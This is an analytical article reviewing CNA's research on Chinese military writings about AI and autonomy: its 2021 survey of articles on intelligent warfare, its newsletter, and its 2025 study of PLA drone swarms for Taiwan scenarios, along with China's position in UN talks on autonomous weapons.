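# CNA's research on Chinese military thinking about AI and autonomy

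## CNA's China division, its analysts and its newsletter

CNA is an independent, non-profit research institution in Arlington, Virginia, that studies defense and security for the US government. It operates the Institute for Public Research and the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research center for the Navy and Marine Corps, according to a 2020 biography of CNA vice president David Finkelstein published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Some CNA staff specialize in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and work from Chinese-language publications by Chinese officers, military scholars and defense engineers.

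Part of that reading concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to carry out a task without continuous human direction. CNA's main public work on the subject consists of an October 2021 survey of Chinese articles on "intelligent warfare", a newsletter that began the following month, and an October 2025 study of drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with some autonomy. The Chinese writers CNA draws on publish in party, government, military and defense-industry outlets, but they do not necessarily state official policy.

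### The division and its sponsors

CNA says it has worked on China since 1998. All the work covered here came out of its China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs Division. On its page about the division, *China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs*, CNA counted 40 in-house analysts, all with Asian-language skills and experience in the region, and called them the largest group of their kind outside government in Washington. The division had two programs, one on China and one on the rest of the Indo-Pacific. CNA has since reorganized, and the *China Studies Program* is now in a Regional, Strategy, and Policy Analysis Division, along with a Russia program that dates from the Cold War. The drone study carries the old division's name, so the change is probably recent.

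The division works for the Department of Defense and unspecified "other sponsors". CNA produced *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) under federal contract N00014-22-D-7001, and a standard disclaimer separates the study's opinions from the official position of the Department of the Navy. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China, and UAV for uncrewed aerial vehicle, a drone.) The sponsorship does show in the questions CNA's analysts ask. Both the survey and the drone study end with implications for US forces, and neither focuses on what Chinese military AI would mean for, say, Vietnam or Chinese civilians. This gives little reason to doubt the analysts' account of what a given Chinese article contains, which anyone who reads Chinese can check.

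Both reports are also marked "Distribution Statement A", which the Pentagon uses for documents that anyone may read. Its other distribution statements limit documents to narrower audiences, such as government agencies and their contractors. The public reports are therefore the part of CNA's output that passed a release review, and outsiders cannot tell how large that part is. If CNA has published nothing on a Chinese program, it may have found nothing, it may not have been asked to look, or its findings may be in a restricted report.

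CNA can also take months to release a study. The drone study's file number contains the year 2024, Finkelstein dated its introduction February 2025, and CNA approved the final version in October 2025. The Chinese writings it covers stop in 2024.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligent

The PLA divides modern war into eras by technology. Its term "form of war" (*zhanzheng xingtai*) refers to the main technical attributes of an era's weapons and systems, and much of the Chinese debate about AI is over what the newest form will look like.

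In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe three stages of warfare. Mechanized warfare, which covers much of the twentieth century, replaced human strength with machines. Success depended on how far and fast tanks, ships and aircraft could go and how much their ammunition could destroy. A transition to informatized warfare began in the 1990s. In this stage, networks tie those platforms together into a "system-of-systems", and the side that gathers information and denies it to the enemy has the advantage. In the third stage, intelligent warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), AI and autonomous systems are the decisive technologies.

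The step from informatized to intelligent warfare is the less obvious one, since both depend on computers. In intelligent warfare, AI takes over some of the work that information systems help people do. For example, an officer in an informatized force might pick a target from a radar picture sent over a network, while in an intelligent force, software might rank the targets and assign a drone to each.

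The stages describe the PLA's goals at least as much as its existing capabilities, and the PLA started to theorize about the next stage before finishing the current one. In November 2020 China's Ministry of National Defense said that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and had made "significant progress" in informatization, which implies that informatization was incomplete.

On October 18, 2017, in his report to the Chinese Communist Party's 19th congress, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Party congresses meet once every five years and are major occasions for setting policy, so a phrase in the leader's report gives military writers both a topic and permission to discuss it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan chose the day of the report as the starting point of their survey. "Military intelligentization" covers AI for any military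 purpose, while "intelligent warfare" tends to mean its use in fighting. Chinese writers often use the two terms together and do not always distinguish between them.

China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", as NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, noted. Six years later, Finkelstein wrote in his introduction to the drone study that PLA analysts had already determined that war had moved into the era of intelligent warfare. Some of this apparently large shift may come from the difference in sources, since the white paper is a government statement and the later judgment is that of analysts.

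Chinese writers often use an American model, the OODA loop, to explain why AI should matter so much. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide, act, the cycle that a combatant repeats throughout a fight. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a fast-moving object (observe). The crew works out that it is a missile and not an airliner (orient), the captain chooses to shoot it down (decide), and the ship fires (act). The crew then checks whether it hit the missile, and the cycle starts again. A side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed.

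AI could plausibly shorten every step of the loop by sifting sensor data, classifying the object, proposing a response and guiding the weapon. The third step is the problem, because if the machine needs one second and the captain needs thirty, the captain slows the loop down. This is why the Chinese argument about how much of the deciding people should keep recurs throughout CNA's material.

### The analysts

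Kevin Pollpeter, the lead author of the 2021 survey, worked on space and information warfare before AI. According to CNA's biography, Pollpeter is an expert on China's space program and a Chinese linguist, with a doctorate in defense studies from King's College London and earlier posts at RAND, the Defense Group Inc. and a University of California institute. In 2010 Pollpeter published a chapter on informatization and joint operations in the PLA. Informatization is the stage before intelligent warfare, so the survey continues that earlier work. An older CNA page lists an appearance at a hearing on China's advanced weapons in February 2017, eight months before Xi's speech, on a panel about counterspace, unmanned and AI weapons. In 2024 Pollpeter became research director at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's center for research on Chinese aerospace power.

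Amanda Kerrigan wrote the survey with Pollpeter, and Andrew Ilachinski contributed to it. Timothy Ditter wrote the drone study, with contributions by Eleanor Harvey.

Two directors were involved in both reports. Finkelstein, a former Army officer with a Princeton doctorate in Chinese history, served on the Joint Staff as director for Asian analyses, then built CNA's China division and led it for almost two decades. CNA's current page lists Finkelstein as Distinguished Research Fellow for National Security Affairs. Maryanne Kivlehan-Wise, who approved both reports for CNA, still directs the China Studies Program. Kivlehan-Wise's research interests include China's media reforms and strategic communications, according to a 2024 USCC biography. That background is useful because the office draws so much of its evidence from party-controlled media.

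Pollpeter and Finkelstein trained mainly in languages, history and defense policy. This is the right training for working out what a Chinese officer means and whether the journal that published him carries any weight, but it is less helpful for judging whether the drone swarm he describes would work. Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge a similar limit in their sources, warning that opinions in the Chinese press may not match current technology.

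### The newsletter

CNA launched *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, a biweekly newsletter, on November 2, 2021, and used the first issue to advertise the new survey. CNA publishes the newsletter under the institution's name. It kept roughly to its biweekly schedule and had reached issue 20 by August 11, 2022.

The newsletter covers much more than the PLA. Its sections vary with the news but usually cover military affairs, unmanned systems, future warfare, industry, research, the AI workforce, government policy and international cooperation. Early issues reported on China's first guidelines on AI ethics, the troubled stock market listing of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, and an AI "prosecutor" that scientists had built for a district office in Shanghai.

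The first issue led with the Zhuhai Airshow, China's main aerospace exhibition, where the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) had shown a line of drones called Feihong. The largest attraction in the line, the FH-97, resembled an experimental American drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie. CNA reported CASC's claim that the FH-97 could operate fully autonomously where an enemy denies communications. CNA also noted that CASC normally makes missiles and launch vehicles, while another state-owned company dominates aircraft. It inferred that CASC's move into drones "likely" indicated how much importance the PLA attached to them, and a tacit policy of allowing competition. Such commentary is rare in the newsletter, and most items only summarize.

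A typical summary appeared in issue 5, of December 16, 2021. It had a headline about a *PLA Daily* article's call for more training on AI-enabled command and control, followed by the article's title in English, two paragraphs on its argument, and an endnote citing the original. The Chinese writers argued that AI will cut the OODA loop to seconds. The flow of information will then matter less than what they called "cognitive flow", and the side with a "decision advantage" will tend to win. They expected machines to gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans keep planning, final decisions and top-level control. They therefore recommended that officers practice with AI decision tools in large numbers of simulations, run inside the theater commands (the PLA's regional joint headquarters) and between them and the services.

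Four weeks later, in issue 6, CNA summarized a *China Military Online* article by Zhang Dequn, Wu Yongliang and Qiu Bin on the same subject. They too expected AI to change command, but they argued that the more AI enters command decisions, the more important people become. CNA flagged this claim as counterintuitive. They wrote that humans must decide "who to fight, where to fight, and what goals to fight," and that AI's role in command should be limited to analyzing the situation and the major problems. They also worried that more links between headquarters would give an enemy more to disrupt, including the supply chains behind the technology.

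Both groups of writers reserve the final decision for people, but they differ in emphasis. The *PLA Daily* writers wanted officers to rely on decision-making tools to seize the initiative, while Zhang and colleagues feared that a war could escalate if machines were allowed to choose. CNA reported both articles accurately enough for readers to notice this difference, but did not compare them.

CNA sometimes compared Chinese articles itself. In issue 20 it reported a claim on the website of Phoenix News, a Hong Kong network that the Chinese government partly owns, that Russia had shot down more than 100 Ukrainian drones with layered air defenses. According to the Phoenix item, the systems handed targets to one another by range and used antiaircraft guns against drones too cheap to merit a missile. CNA pointed out that an article in the previous issue was much more pessimistic. It described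 costly missiles spent on inexpensive drones, defenses that several drones at once could overwhelm, and radars that missed small targets. CNA then added a *PLA Daily* article that predicted drones would remain hard to counter for the foreseeable future. The three articles disagreed about the same war within a few weeks, so anyone who read only the Phoenix item would have gotten the wrong idea of what Chinese writers had concluded.

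Some items are secondhand. CNA relied on the *South China Morning Post* for its report that researchers at the PLA's Naval University of Engineering had used AI to design a handgun-sized coil gun (a weapon that fires its round by electromagnetism). It relied on the US Naval Institute's analysis of satellite images for its report of two suspected uncrewed vessels at a base near Dalian. The endnotes identify these sources, but an item that began as a Chinese journal article and passed through a Hong Kong newspaper has had two sets of editors before it reaches the reader. CNA also makes small slips. In issue 5, it wrote that a *PLA Daily* article outlined four methods of cognitive warfare (operations meant to influence how an enemy perceives, thinks and decides), but it listed only three: confusing the enemy with a mix of real and false information, misdirecting its thinking, and breaking its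 will.

A running digest like this is useful mostly for showing when a theme appears and whether it persists. Cognitive warfare was the subject of "another substantive article" in the December 2021 issue, and in June 2022 CNA noted that *PLA Daily* had run a number of articles on it and on future warfare. The June issue included an article that discussed "Mosaic Warfare", a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and predicted self-organizing systems of humans and machines. The digest therefore also shows how Chinese writers react to particular American programs, quite soon after those reactions appear in print.

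The newsletter cannot establish how common any view is. CNA did not state how many articles its staff read for an issue or how they chose which to include, so readers cannot calculate what share of the articles expressed a given view. Chinese editors also select what to publish, and several pieces on one theme may mean only that an editor commissioned a series. The January 2022 issue, for example, carried an article from a *China Military Online* series called "The Winning Mechanism of War". The 2021 survey was more controlled, with fixed dates and search terms and a set of 52 articles. The newsletter is better than the survey at catching something new, but it provides weaker support for claims about what most Chinese writers think.

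### How CNA translates

Readers who don't know Chinese depend on CNA's translations, which appear within its reports as quotations, titles, terms and diagrams. The notes in the 2021 survey generally give an article's title in English, pinyin (the standard romanization) and Chinese characters. Li Dapeng's 2019 article in *China Youth Daily*, for instance, is "How Do You Fight an Intelligent War?" (*Zhinenghua zhanzheng zenme da*). The newsletter usually omits the pinyin but keeps the characters, which let other researchers find the original and dispute the translation.

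The drone study also reproduces three diagrams from Chinese journals with English labels, each credited "Translation by CNA". They show how a command ship might control uncrewed systems during a landing, a drone formation for blockading an island, and a sequence for defeating an incoming swarm. A diagram is harder to quote selectively than a paragraph because the reader sees the whole scheme and can ask what is missing.

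CNA does not always translate Chinese terms consistently. It uses "intelligent warfare" in the survey and "intelligentized warfare" in the August 2022 newsletter for what is evidently the same idea, so a search for one phrase will miss some of its work. Some quotations follow the Chinese so closely that they are unclear. In CNA's version, Zhang and colleagues warn that without human control a war may "escalate or even break away", which presumably means that it would slip out of anyone's control. One reference in the drone study gives the English title of a 2024 article by Chen Huijie and colleagues, on simulated drone swarms in a blockade, alongside Chinese characters that do not match it. The characters mean roughly "impose and maintain a blockade on an island", followed by the name of the journal, and a search for them would probably not turn up the article.

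## The 2021 survey of Chinese articles on intelligent warfare

Pollpeter and Kerrigan ran a keyword search for Chinese press articles on "intelligent warfare" or "military intelligentization" published between October 18, 2017, the day of Xi Jinping's speech, and December 1, 2020. They found 52 articles in six outlets and coded each one by its themes.

*PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, published 69 percent of the articles, or about 36 of the 52. The others came from *Study Times* (9 percent), *China Social Science News* (8 percent), *China National Defense News* (6 percent), *Science & Technology Daily* (4 percent) and *China Youth Daily* (4 percent). Over a quarter of the articles had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest-level institute for military science. The sample therefore gives a fair picture of what the PLA would print in its own newspaper, but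 little evidence of what weapons engineers or procurement officers thought.

Newspaper essays also differ greatly from doctrine, which sets out how forces should organize and fight. Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that the articles contain little discussion of technical questions. An officer can write in *PLA Daily* that drones will choose their own targets, even if no unit has such a drone or has asked for one.

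### What CNA counted

Human-machine teaming came up in 34 of the 52 articles. At least one of data, algorithms and computing power came up in 31, and ethics in 11. About a fifth of the articles discussed the future battlefield.

These figures show how many articles discuss each topic, whatever their position on it. An article arguing that officers should approve every strike and one predicting that software will replace those officers would both count toward the 34. When describing opinions, Pollpeter and Kerrigan usually write "most", "some" or "a minority" without giving a number. Readers can count the articles in the footnote, but those may only be examples.

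The topic counts also need some care, because a single editorial decision could account for seven or more of the 31 articles on data, algorithms and computing power. In the fall of 2019, the Academy of Military Sciences ran a weekly series on military data in *PLA Daily*, with at least seven installments. The series title includes the phrase "military intelligentization", so CNA's search would probably have caught all of them.

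CNA does not list the 52 articles. Its references include only about 40 Chinese articles that could belong to the sample, so outsiders cannot identify at least a dozen. CNA also cites texts from outside the sample. Its source for the idea that cognitive warfare allows "winning without fighting" by sapping enemy morale is a *PLA Daily* article of October 17, 2017, one day too early for the sample. Its only sources for the prediction that falsifying an enemy's data will become more common in intelligent warfare are two articles on cyberspace in *China Military Science*, from 2014 and early 2017. These three articles cannot show how writers responded to Xi's speech, though they may represent PLA thinking well. CNA also dates an article by Luo Fengqi to December 27, 2020, after the cutoff, but this is probably a typing error, since the web address in the same note gives February 27.

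### Who commands

Few of the articles define intelligent warfare. One that does, by Xu Jinhua, Huang Heqing and Yuan Yi, describes AI used throughout the military to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". All the writers who discuss the point expect AI to reduce the need for people on the battlefield, but they disagree about how much of the commanding it will take over.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that most of the Chinese writers believe people will remain decisive in intelligent warfare. These writers argue that people will still have to invent, design, produce and manage the machines; that war is a conflict between people, so winning means influencing people; and that machines cannot match human ingenuity, creativity and flexibility.

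The first reason is weak, because people also design and build naval mines, but nobody commands a mine once it is in the water. The second is about the purpose of war, and a general could accept it and still let software run the battle. Only the third directly concerns command, and it depends on how good AI becomes. Xu Li, one of its firmest defenders, adds that every weapon has an "Achilles heel" and that people are better at finding it.

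Some of these writers explicitly cite the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. An author writing in a party-controlled newspaper has reason to affirm this, whatever he expects of the technology. The PLA has long claimed that its political conviction and willpower give it an advantage over its opponents, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that widespread autonomy could make both matter less.

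The minority bases its argument on speed. Dong Jianmin writes that the battlefield will change faster than the human brain can "efficiently process". Other writers expect decision times to fall from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. Li Minghai cites the 2016 match in which Google's AlphaGo program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and concludes that such systems will take people "out of the loop". Machines now support human decisions, but Li expects the roles to reverse.

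CNA's footnotes suggest that these two camps overlap heavily. CNA cites six articles for the shift toward machine command, and it cites five of them elsewhere for the view that people remain essential. Li's article, for example, is a source both for the AlphaGo argument and for the claim that machines cannot replace human creativity. A writer can hold both views without contradiction, by expecting software to make the split-second decisions while people choose the aims of the war, or by expecting human command now and machine command in some later decade. But the overlap means that "most" and "a minority" describe arguments better than groups of authors, many of whom may not be on either side.

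The more practical disagreement is over the level at which people command. Pollpeter and Kerrigan find broad agreement that people will decide when to start fighting, draw up plans and decide when to stop. For decisions below that level, Xu wants commanders "at all levels" to make them personally and issue the combat orders, and calls total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Dong Wei and Gao Kai would have people deploy the forces, choose targets, assign missions and define success, after which the weapons would scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei give people an even smaller role, in which they set the goals and supply the software and data, and AI carries out the mission. All of these writers could say that humans remain in control, so readers can tell little from that phrase alone about how a Chinese weapon would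 work.

The strictest position in the survey has no usable source. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that one article "appears to argue" for human control of autonomous weapons throughout the OODA loop, but the only source they cite, in note 48, is Wang Gungwu's "Upgrading the Migrant: Neither Huaqiao nor Huaren", a chapter in a 1998 book on Chinese communities overseas. This is almost certainly a mix-up, perhaps by citation software, since several of the military authors are also named Wang. Readers cannot tell which article CNA meant, though Xu's article supports a similar position. The chapter also appears in the reference list and in note 32, on the precision of machines and the creativity of people, but that note also cites two relevant articles, so its claim still has support.

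### First strikes, weak points and the enemy's mind

Some of the writers think AI will favor whoever attacks first. Chong Zhiqiang calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war and expects intelligent warfare to strengthen it. Wang Ronghui describes autonomous weapons that a military could scatter over a wide area in advance, leave in ambush and activate for a surprise attack. Li Minghai writes that unmanned systems can switch combat roles, which makes operations more "daring and risky".

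From this, Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA may seek to strike first with autonomous systems, a tendency that its "active defense" strategy could reinforce. This inference goes beyond the articles, which describe what the technology would make possible but don't set out a plan. They also found no discussion in the articles of how a first strike might escalate a war. That gap is worrying, but these are short essays about technology, and escalation may have been outside their subject. Zhang Dequn and colleagues later raised the concern in their January 2022 article.

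Several writers also expect AI to make war more likely, because cheap robots reduce the money and lives spent on fighting and let weak countries "even the odds" against strong ones. The robots could also help terrorists. Others answer that AI weapons, like nuclear weapons, could become so destructive that states would act to restrain them. CNA cites the same article, by Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang, on both sides of this question too.

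Pollpeter and Kerrigan read the passages about weak countries as a possible sign that Chinese writers see AI as a way to defeat the United States. They note that China's own weaker opponents could use the same weapons against it. The Chinese writers did not propose AI as a cure for the PLA's "five incapables", a Chinese term for the inability of some officers to judge a situation, understand their orders, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The omission is striking because decision software seems aimed at exactly these problems.

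The same press discusses AI's weaknesses fairly openly. AI needs electricity, networks and command centers, and an enemy can bomb, jam or hack all of them. Corrupted data and disguises can fool it. It also handles unexpected situations badly, because combat, unlike Go, doesn't provide complete information. Most of this comes from Luo's article, which CNA cites for all three weaknesses. Luo wrote in early 2020, before large language models came into wide use, so the point about inflexibility is probably the most dated.

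Chinese writers treat cognitive warfare as an important part of intelligent warfare, and some as the most important part. They use the term very broadly, to cover faked sounds and images online, tampering with an enemy's command software, and taking control of its machines. Dong Jianmin gives the example of a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to seize 6 of the 13 drones. Dong calls this the prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", although the Russians took control of drones rather than human minds.

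Some of the claims are not credible. Lu Shaode, citing unnamed media reports, writes that the US military used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007 and that Russia has a "zombie gun". Two other writers propose using electroencephalograms to "inject" thoughts into a person's brain, but an electroencephalogram only records the brain's electrical activity. CNA reports these ideas without saying that they are implausible. Their publication suggests that articles in these outlets may have had little technical checking.

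Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare, and that a doctrine would probably have to wait for one. The open disagreement suggests that nobody had imposed an official line on the press, but it is weaker evidence about what the PLA had settled in classified documents. Pollpeter and Kerrigan still expected the PLA to adopt AI while the debate continued, because the military benefits were large and Xi had ordered it.

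### Ethics and liability

The 11 articles on ethics raise three main worries. The first is that machines will kill indiscriminately, because they cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers and feel no compassion or guilt. The second is that people will become numb to killing when war looks like a video game and a "rain of bullets" becomes a line of code. The third is that nobody will be responsible. Zhao and Zhang list those who might be held responsible as controllers, arms dealers, programmers, purchasers, field commanders, maintainers and the weapons themselves. Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu fear that spreading responsibility so widely will weaken each person's sense of guilt.

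In January 2018, Chen Cong proposed a way to assign liability. When a system must act too fast for people to take part, as in air defense, the developer would be liable. When people and machines work as a team and people make the decisions, the people would be responsible for human error. When AI only supplies data, simulations or predictions, the commander would be responsible.

The scheme is clear, but it has gaps. It does not hold responsible the commander who switched on the air defense system, perhaps near an airport, and it does not cover errors by the machine in the mixed team. It is also hard to reconcile with the laws of war, under which commanders must answer for attacks that fail to distinguish civilians or cause excessive harm to them, as Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum stresses in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

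Several writers want international rules, though they rarely specify any. One exception is Yuan Yi, who argued in *PLA Daily* in October 2019 that the major powers bear the most responsibility because they develop and use most of these weapons. Yuan suggested that one of them be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively, but did not say which. The proposal is more restrictive than anything China was offering at the United Nations.

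Pollpeter and Kerrigan also discuss an article by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution. Fu and Allen called for some degree of human control, and Fu wanted official US-Chinese negotiations on norms. But the article was written for foreign readers and appeared in the American magazine *Noema* on December 17, 2020, after the survey's cutoff, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese officers were telling one another.

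### China at the United Nations

The articles on ethics led Pollpeter and Kerrigan to suggest that China was open to dialogue on rules for military AI, though they recognized that its official position was narrow. In an April 2018 paper for the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, China showed interest in banning only "fully autonomous lethal weapon systems", which operate with no human control. It called arms control in this area "very complex" and opposed limits on developing AI technology, because civilians use it too. Pollpeter and Kerrigan judged that this position would permit the vast majority of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

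In December 2016 China supported a legally binding protocol like the one on blinding laser weapons, but the 2018 paper dropped that support, according to an essay in Lawfare. On April 13, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation did call for a new protocol, but only against the use of fully autonomous weapons. China told the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it did not support banning their development or production. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) pointed out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

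China kept its definition narrow in later papers. In a working paper for the expert group, China (2022) urged countries to balance "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns". The paper set five conditions for an unacceptable weapon, which Mako summarizes for the Lieber Institute: it must be lethal, allow no human intervention, be impossible to terminate, have indiscriminate effects and evolve in uncontrolled ways. China would ban only weapons that meet all five. A drone that hunts people without human approval would not be banned if it had a working off switch, and few militaries would want a weapon without one.

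China says it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", which means after states agree on definitions and scope. Its narrow definition makes that agreement harder to reach. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that in 2025 China was one of a few states, with Israel, Russia and the United States, that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the group's working description. Most states wanted to delete the word, partly because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. China was also not among the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate.

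China has been cautious since then in what it votes for and signs. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. China abstained, while Russia and the United States voted against it. Bruun and colleagues do not list China among the opponents or abstainers on a separate resolution about military AI, which set up informal talks in Geneva. But in February 2026 China and the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, as reported in Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The declaration's principles included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons.

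China did not join the 60 countries that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to keep nuclear weapons under human control, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. But two months later, Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

CNA correctly predicted that China would talk, but the 11 articles on ethics added little to that forecast because China had already backed a binding protocol at the UN in 2016, before any of the 52 articles appeared. The articles were even less useful for predicting what China would accept, since its diplomats have never endorsed anything like Yuan's promise not to develop highly automated weapons.

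The talks reached their latest decision on November 21, 2026, at a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group meets. After a week in Geneva, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that references to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared overnight. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China.

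The convention works by consensus, so China at least did not block the agreement. The agreement fits China's position because it keeps the discussion going in the forum China prefers and leaves open whether any rules will be binding. If a majority produces a binding text by 2028, China or any other party can still block it there.

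## The 2025 study of drone swarms and Taiwan

Chinese writers were interested in drone swarms well before CNA devoted a study to them. In the 2021 survey, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that the articles they reviewed discussed swarms more than any other unmanned operation, though the survey gave no count. Swarms appealed mainly because they were cheap. Tao Liang, writing in *Study Times* in August 2018, imagined thousands of cheap drones attacking together to exhaust expensive defenses, for "maximum combat effectiveness at a minimal cost". Tao also expected "wars of attrition of swarms", which would presumably favor the country with more drone factories.

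Other writers expected AI to make forces smaller. CNA cites one, Li Minghai, who argued that AI will make each unit so effective that fewer units can do the same job. A small unit could also control a large swarm, though Pollpeter and Kerrigan present Li's argument as the opposite of the swarm argument. In January 2026 Chinese state television described a test in which one soldier could handle more than 200 drones, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200 Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*. The argument for large numbers of cheap weapons also remains current. PLA theorists who favor quantity could lead the PLA to give expensive weapons a lower priority, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*.

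Ditter's main finding in the drone study is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms to help with a possible invasion of Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The PLA wants to be able to use them in either a landing or a blockade, according to the study.

### Sources and selection

Ditter drew on the PLA's professional journals, technical journals from the defense industry, and media that the party or the PLA controls. Finkelstein's introduction also mentions "recent discussions with PLA analysts", which probably means analysts inside the PLA. None of the study's 80 notes cites a conversation, so readers cannot tell what the discussions contributed.

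Unlike Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Ditter does not state a sample size, search terms or a rule for choosing articles. The reference list has 41 entries, 34 of them Chinese, and three of the Chinese ones date from before 2019. Ditter gives the study's period as 2020 to 2024 in the executive summary but 2019 to 2024 in the abstract and conclusion. The discrepancy makes little difference, since only one Chinese source, a *People's Daily* article, dates from 2019.

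The lack of a rule for selecting articles matters more. When Ditter writes that "PRC writings" indicate something, the evidence may be three articles out of five or three out of five thousand. An article dismissing swarms, or containing a plan for a Taiwan landing without them, might not appear in the study.

Many of the journals also have ties to companies that make weapons. The state arms maker NORINCO sponsors or publishes three of them: *Weapon*, *Small Arms* and *Tank and Armored Vehicles*. An institute that produces drones for the PLA sponsors *Command, Control, and Simulation*, which carried two of the articles on island operations. Engineers at these organizations probably know more about drones than the essayists in *PLA Daily*, but their employers have a commercial interest in the PLA buying drones.

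### Four periods and a spending forecast

Ditter divides the history of Chinese military drones into four periods. From the 1960s to the 1980s, China mostly copied Soviet radio-controlled drones for target practice and reconnaissance. In the 1990s and early 2000s it began to develop reconnaissance and combat drones that could stay up for long periods at medium altitude. From the mid-2000s to about 2020 it designed armed drones that looked like the American MQ-9 Reaper and had some autonomy. A period of rapid development began in 2021, with more state support and a turn toward smaller drones that use AI to fly in swarms.

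The last period starts in March 2021, when China's legislature released the 14th Five-Year Plan, which called for "intelligentized weapons and equipment". The government may have made swarms a higher priority that year, but 2021 is a poor date for the start of the technology, because Chinese companies had been flying swarms for years. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) flew nearly 120 small fixed-wing drones in a June 2017 experiment, and one of its subsidiaries flew 200 four months later, according to The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*.

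As evidence that the plan worked, Ditter cites a forecast that China's military spending on drones would rise by 67 percent. It comes from a 2023 report on a drone maker, Aerospace Rainbow, by the brokerage Zhejiang Securities. The brokerage did not start from a figure for what the PLA spends. It assumed that drones take up the same share of the defense budget in China as in the United States, about 0.4 percent, and so arrived at about 6 billion yuan ($840 million) for 2023. It expected the total to pass 10 billion yuan by the end of the plan in 2025, and going from 6 to 10 is a rise of 67 percent. (CNA's translation puts this at the end of the plan's "fifth quarter", but that quarter had ended more than a year before the report came out.)

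Much of this forecast is assumption. Six billion yuan is 0.4 percent of China's announced defense budget of roughly 1.5 trillion. At the same share, 10 billion yuan would require a budget of 2.5 trillion. Growing at about 7 percent a year, the announced budget would reach only about 1.7 trillion by 2025, so the brokerage must also have expected the share for drones to rise to nearly 0.6 percent. It gave as its reason that policy was driving demand. Ditter uses the forecast to show the same thing, so the argument is circular. Ditter does hedge, writing that the procurement budget "may have increased significantly".

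The production data has a similar gap. Ditter explains in a note that CNA found no detailed figures for military drones and used the consumer market as a proxy. One trade association estimates that Chinese companies control 90 percent of that market. China could therefore probably build huge numbers of small drones, but that share does not show how many the PLA has ordered.

### Lessons from two wars

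Chinese writers often cite the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan defeated Armenia. *PLA Daily* described how Azerbaijan turned old An-2 transport planes into decoys that exposed Armenian air defenses. Writers in *Tank and Armored Vehicles* claimed that Azerbaijan's "drone swarm assault tactics" had "reversed the entire situation of the war". Researchers at the Chinese navy's research institute also took the war as proof of what swarms can do.

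These writers blur the distinction between using many drones and using a swarm, in which the drones coordinate with each other. Azerbaijan's success came largely from drones used separately. During the war, The War Zone cited the fighting as an example of weapons used "en masse rather than as part of a truly networked swarm". In "Drones Are Not Equal to Drone Swarms", a 2024 article that is one of Ditter's sources, Wang Yingxun of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics argued that swarms need much more complex algorithms than single drones and are correspondingly harder to control. Ditter nevertheless refers to advantages that swarms "have demonstrated in battle".

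The lessons from Ukraine are more mixed. Zhang Wentang, writing in 2023 in the journal of China's defense-industry regulator, called drones "indispensable" to both sides but listed four weaknesses that the war had exposed. Two were specific to Russia, whose drones were of poor quality and whose air defenses had not prepared for Ukrainian ones. The other two were that larger drones cannot defend themselves well and that new drones are hard to fit into existing forces. Zhang recommended regular drills in drone attack and defense, joint training for crewed and uncrewed units, and more research on swarms. Other authors, writing in *Small Arms*, credited Ukraine's success against Russian infantry to large numbers of small drones and said Russia's best response was a handheld jammer.

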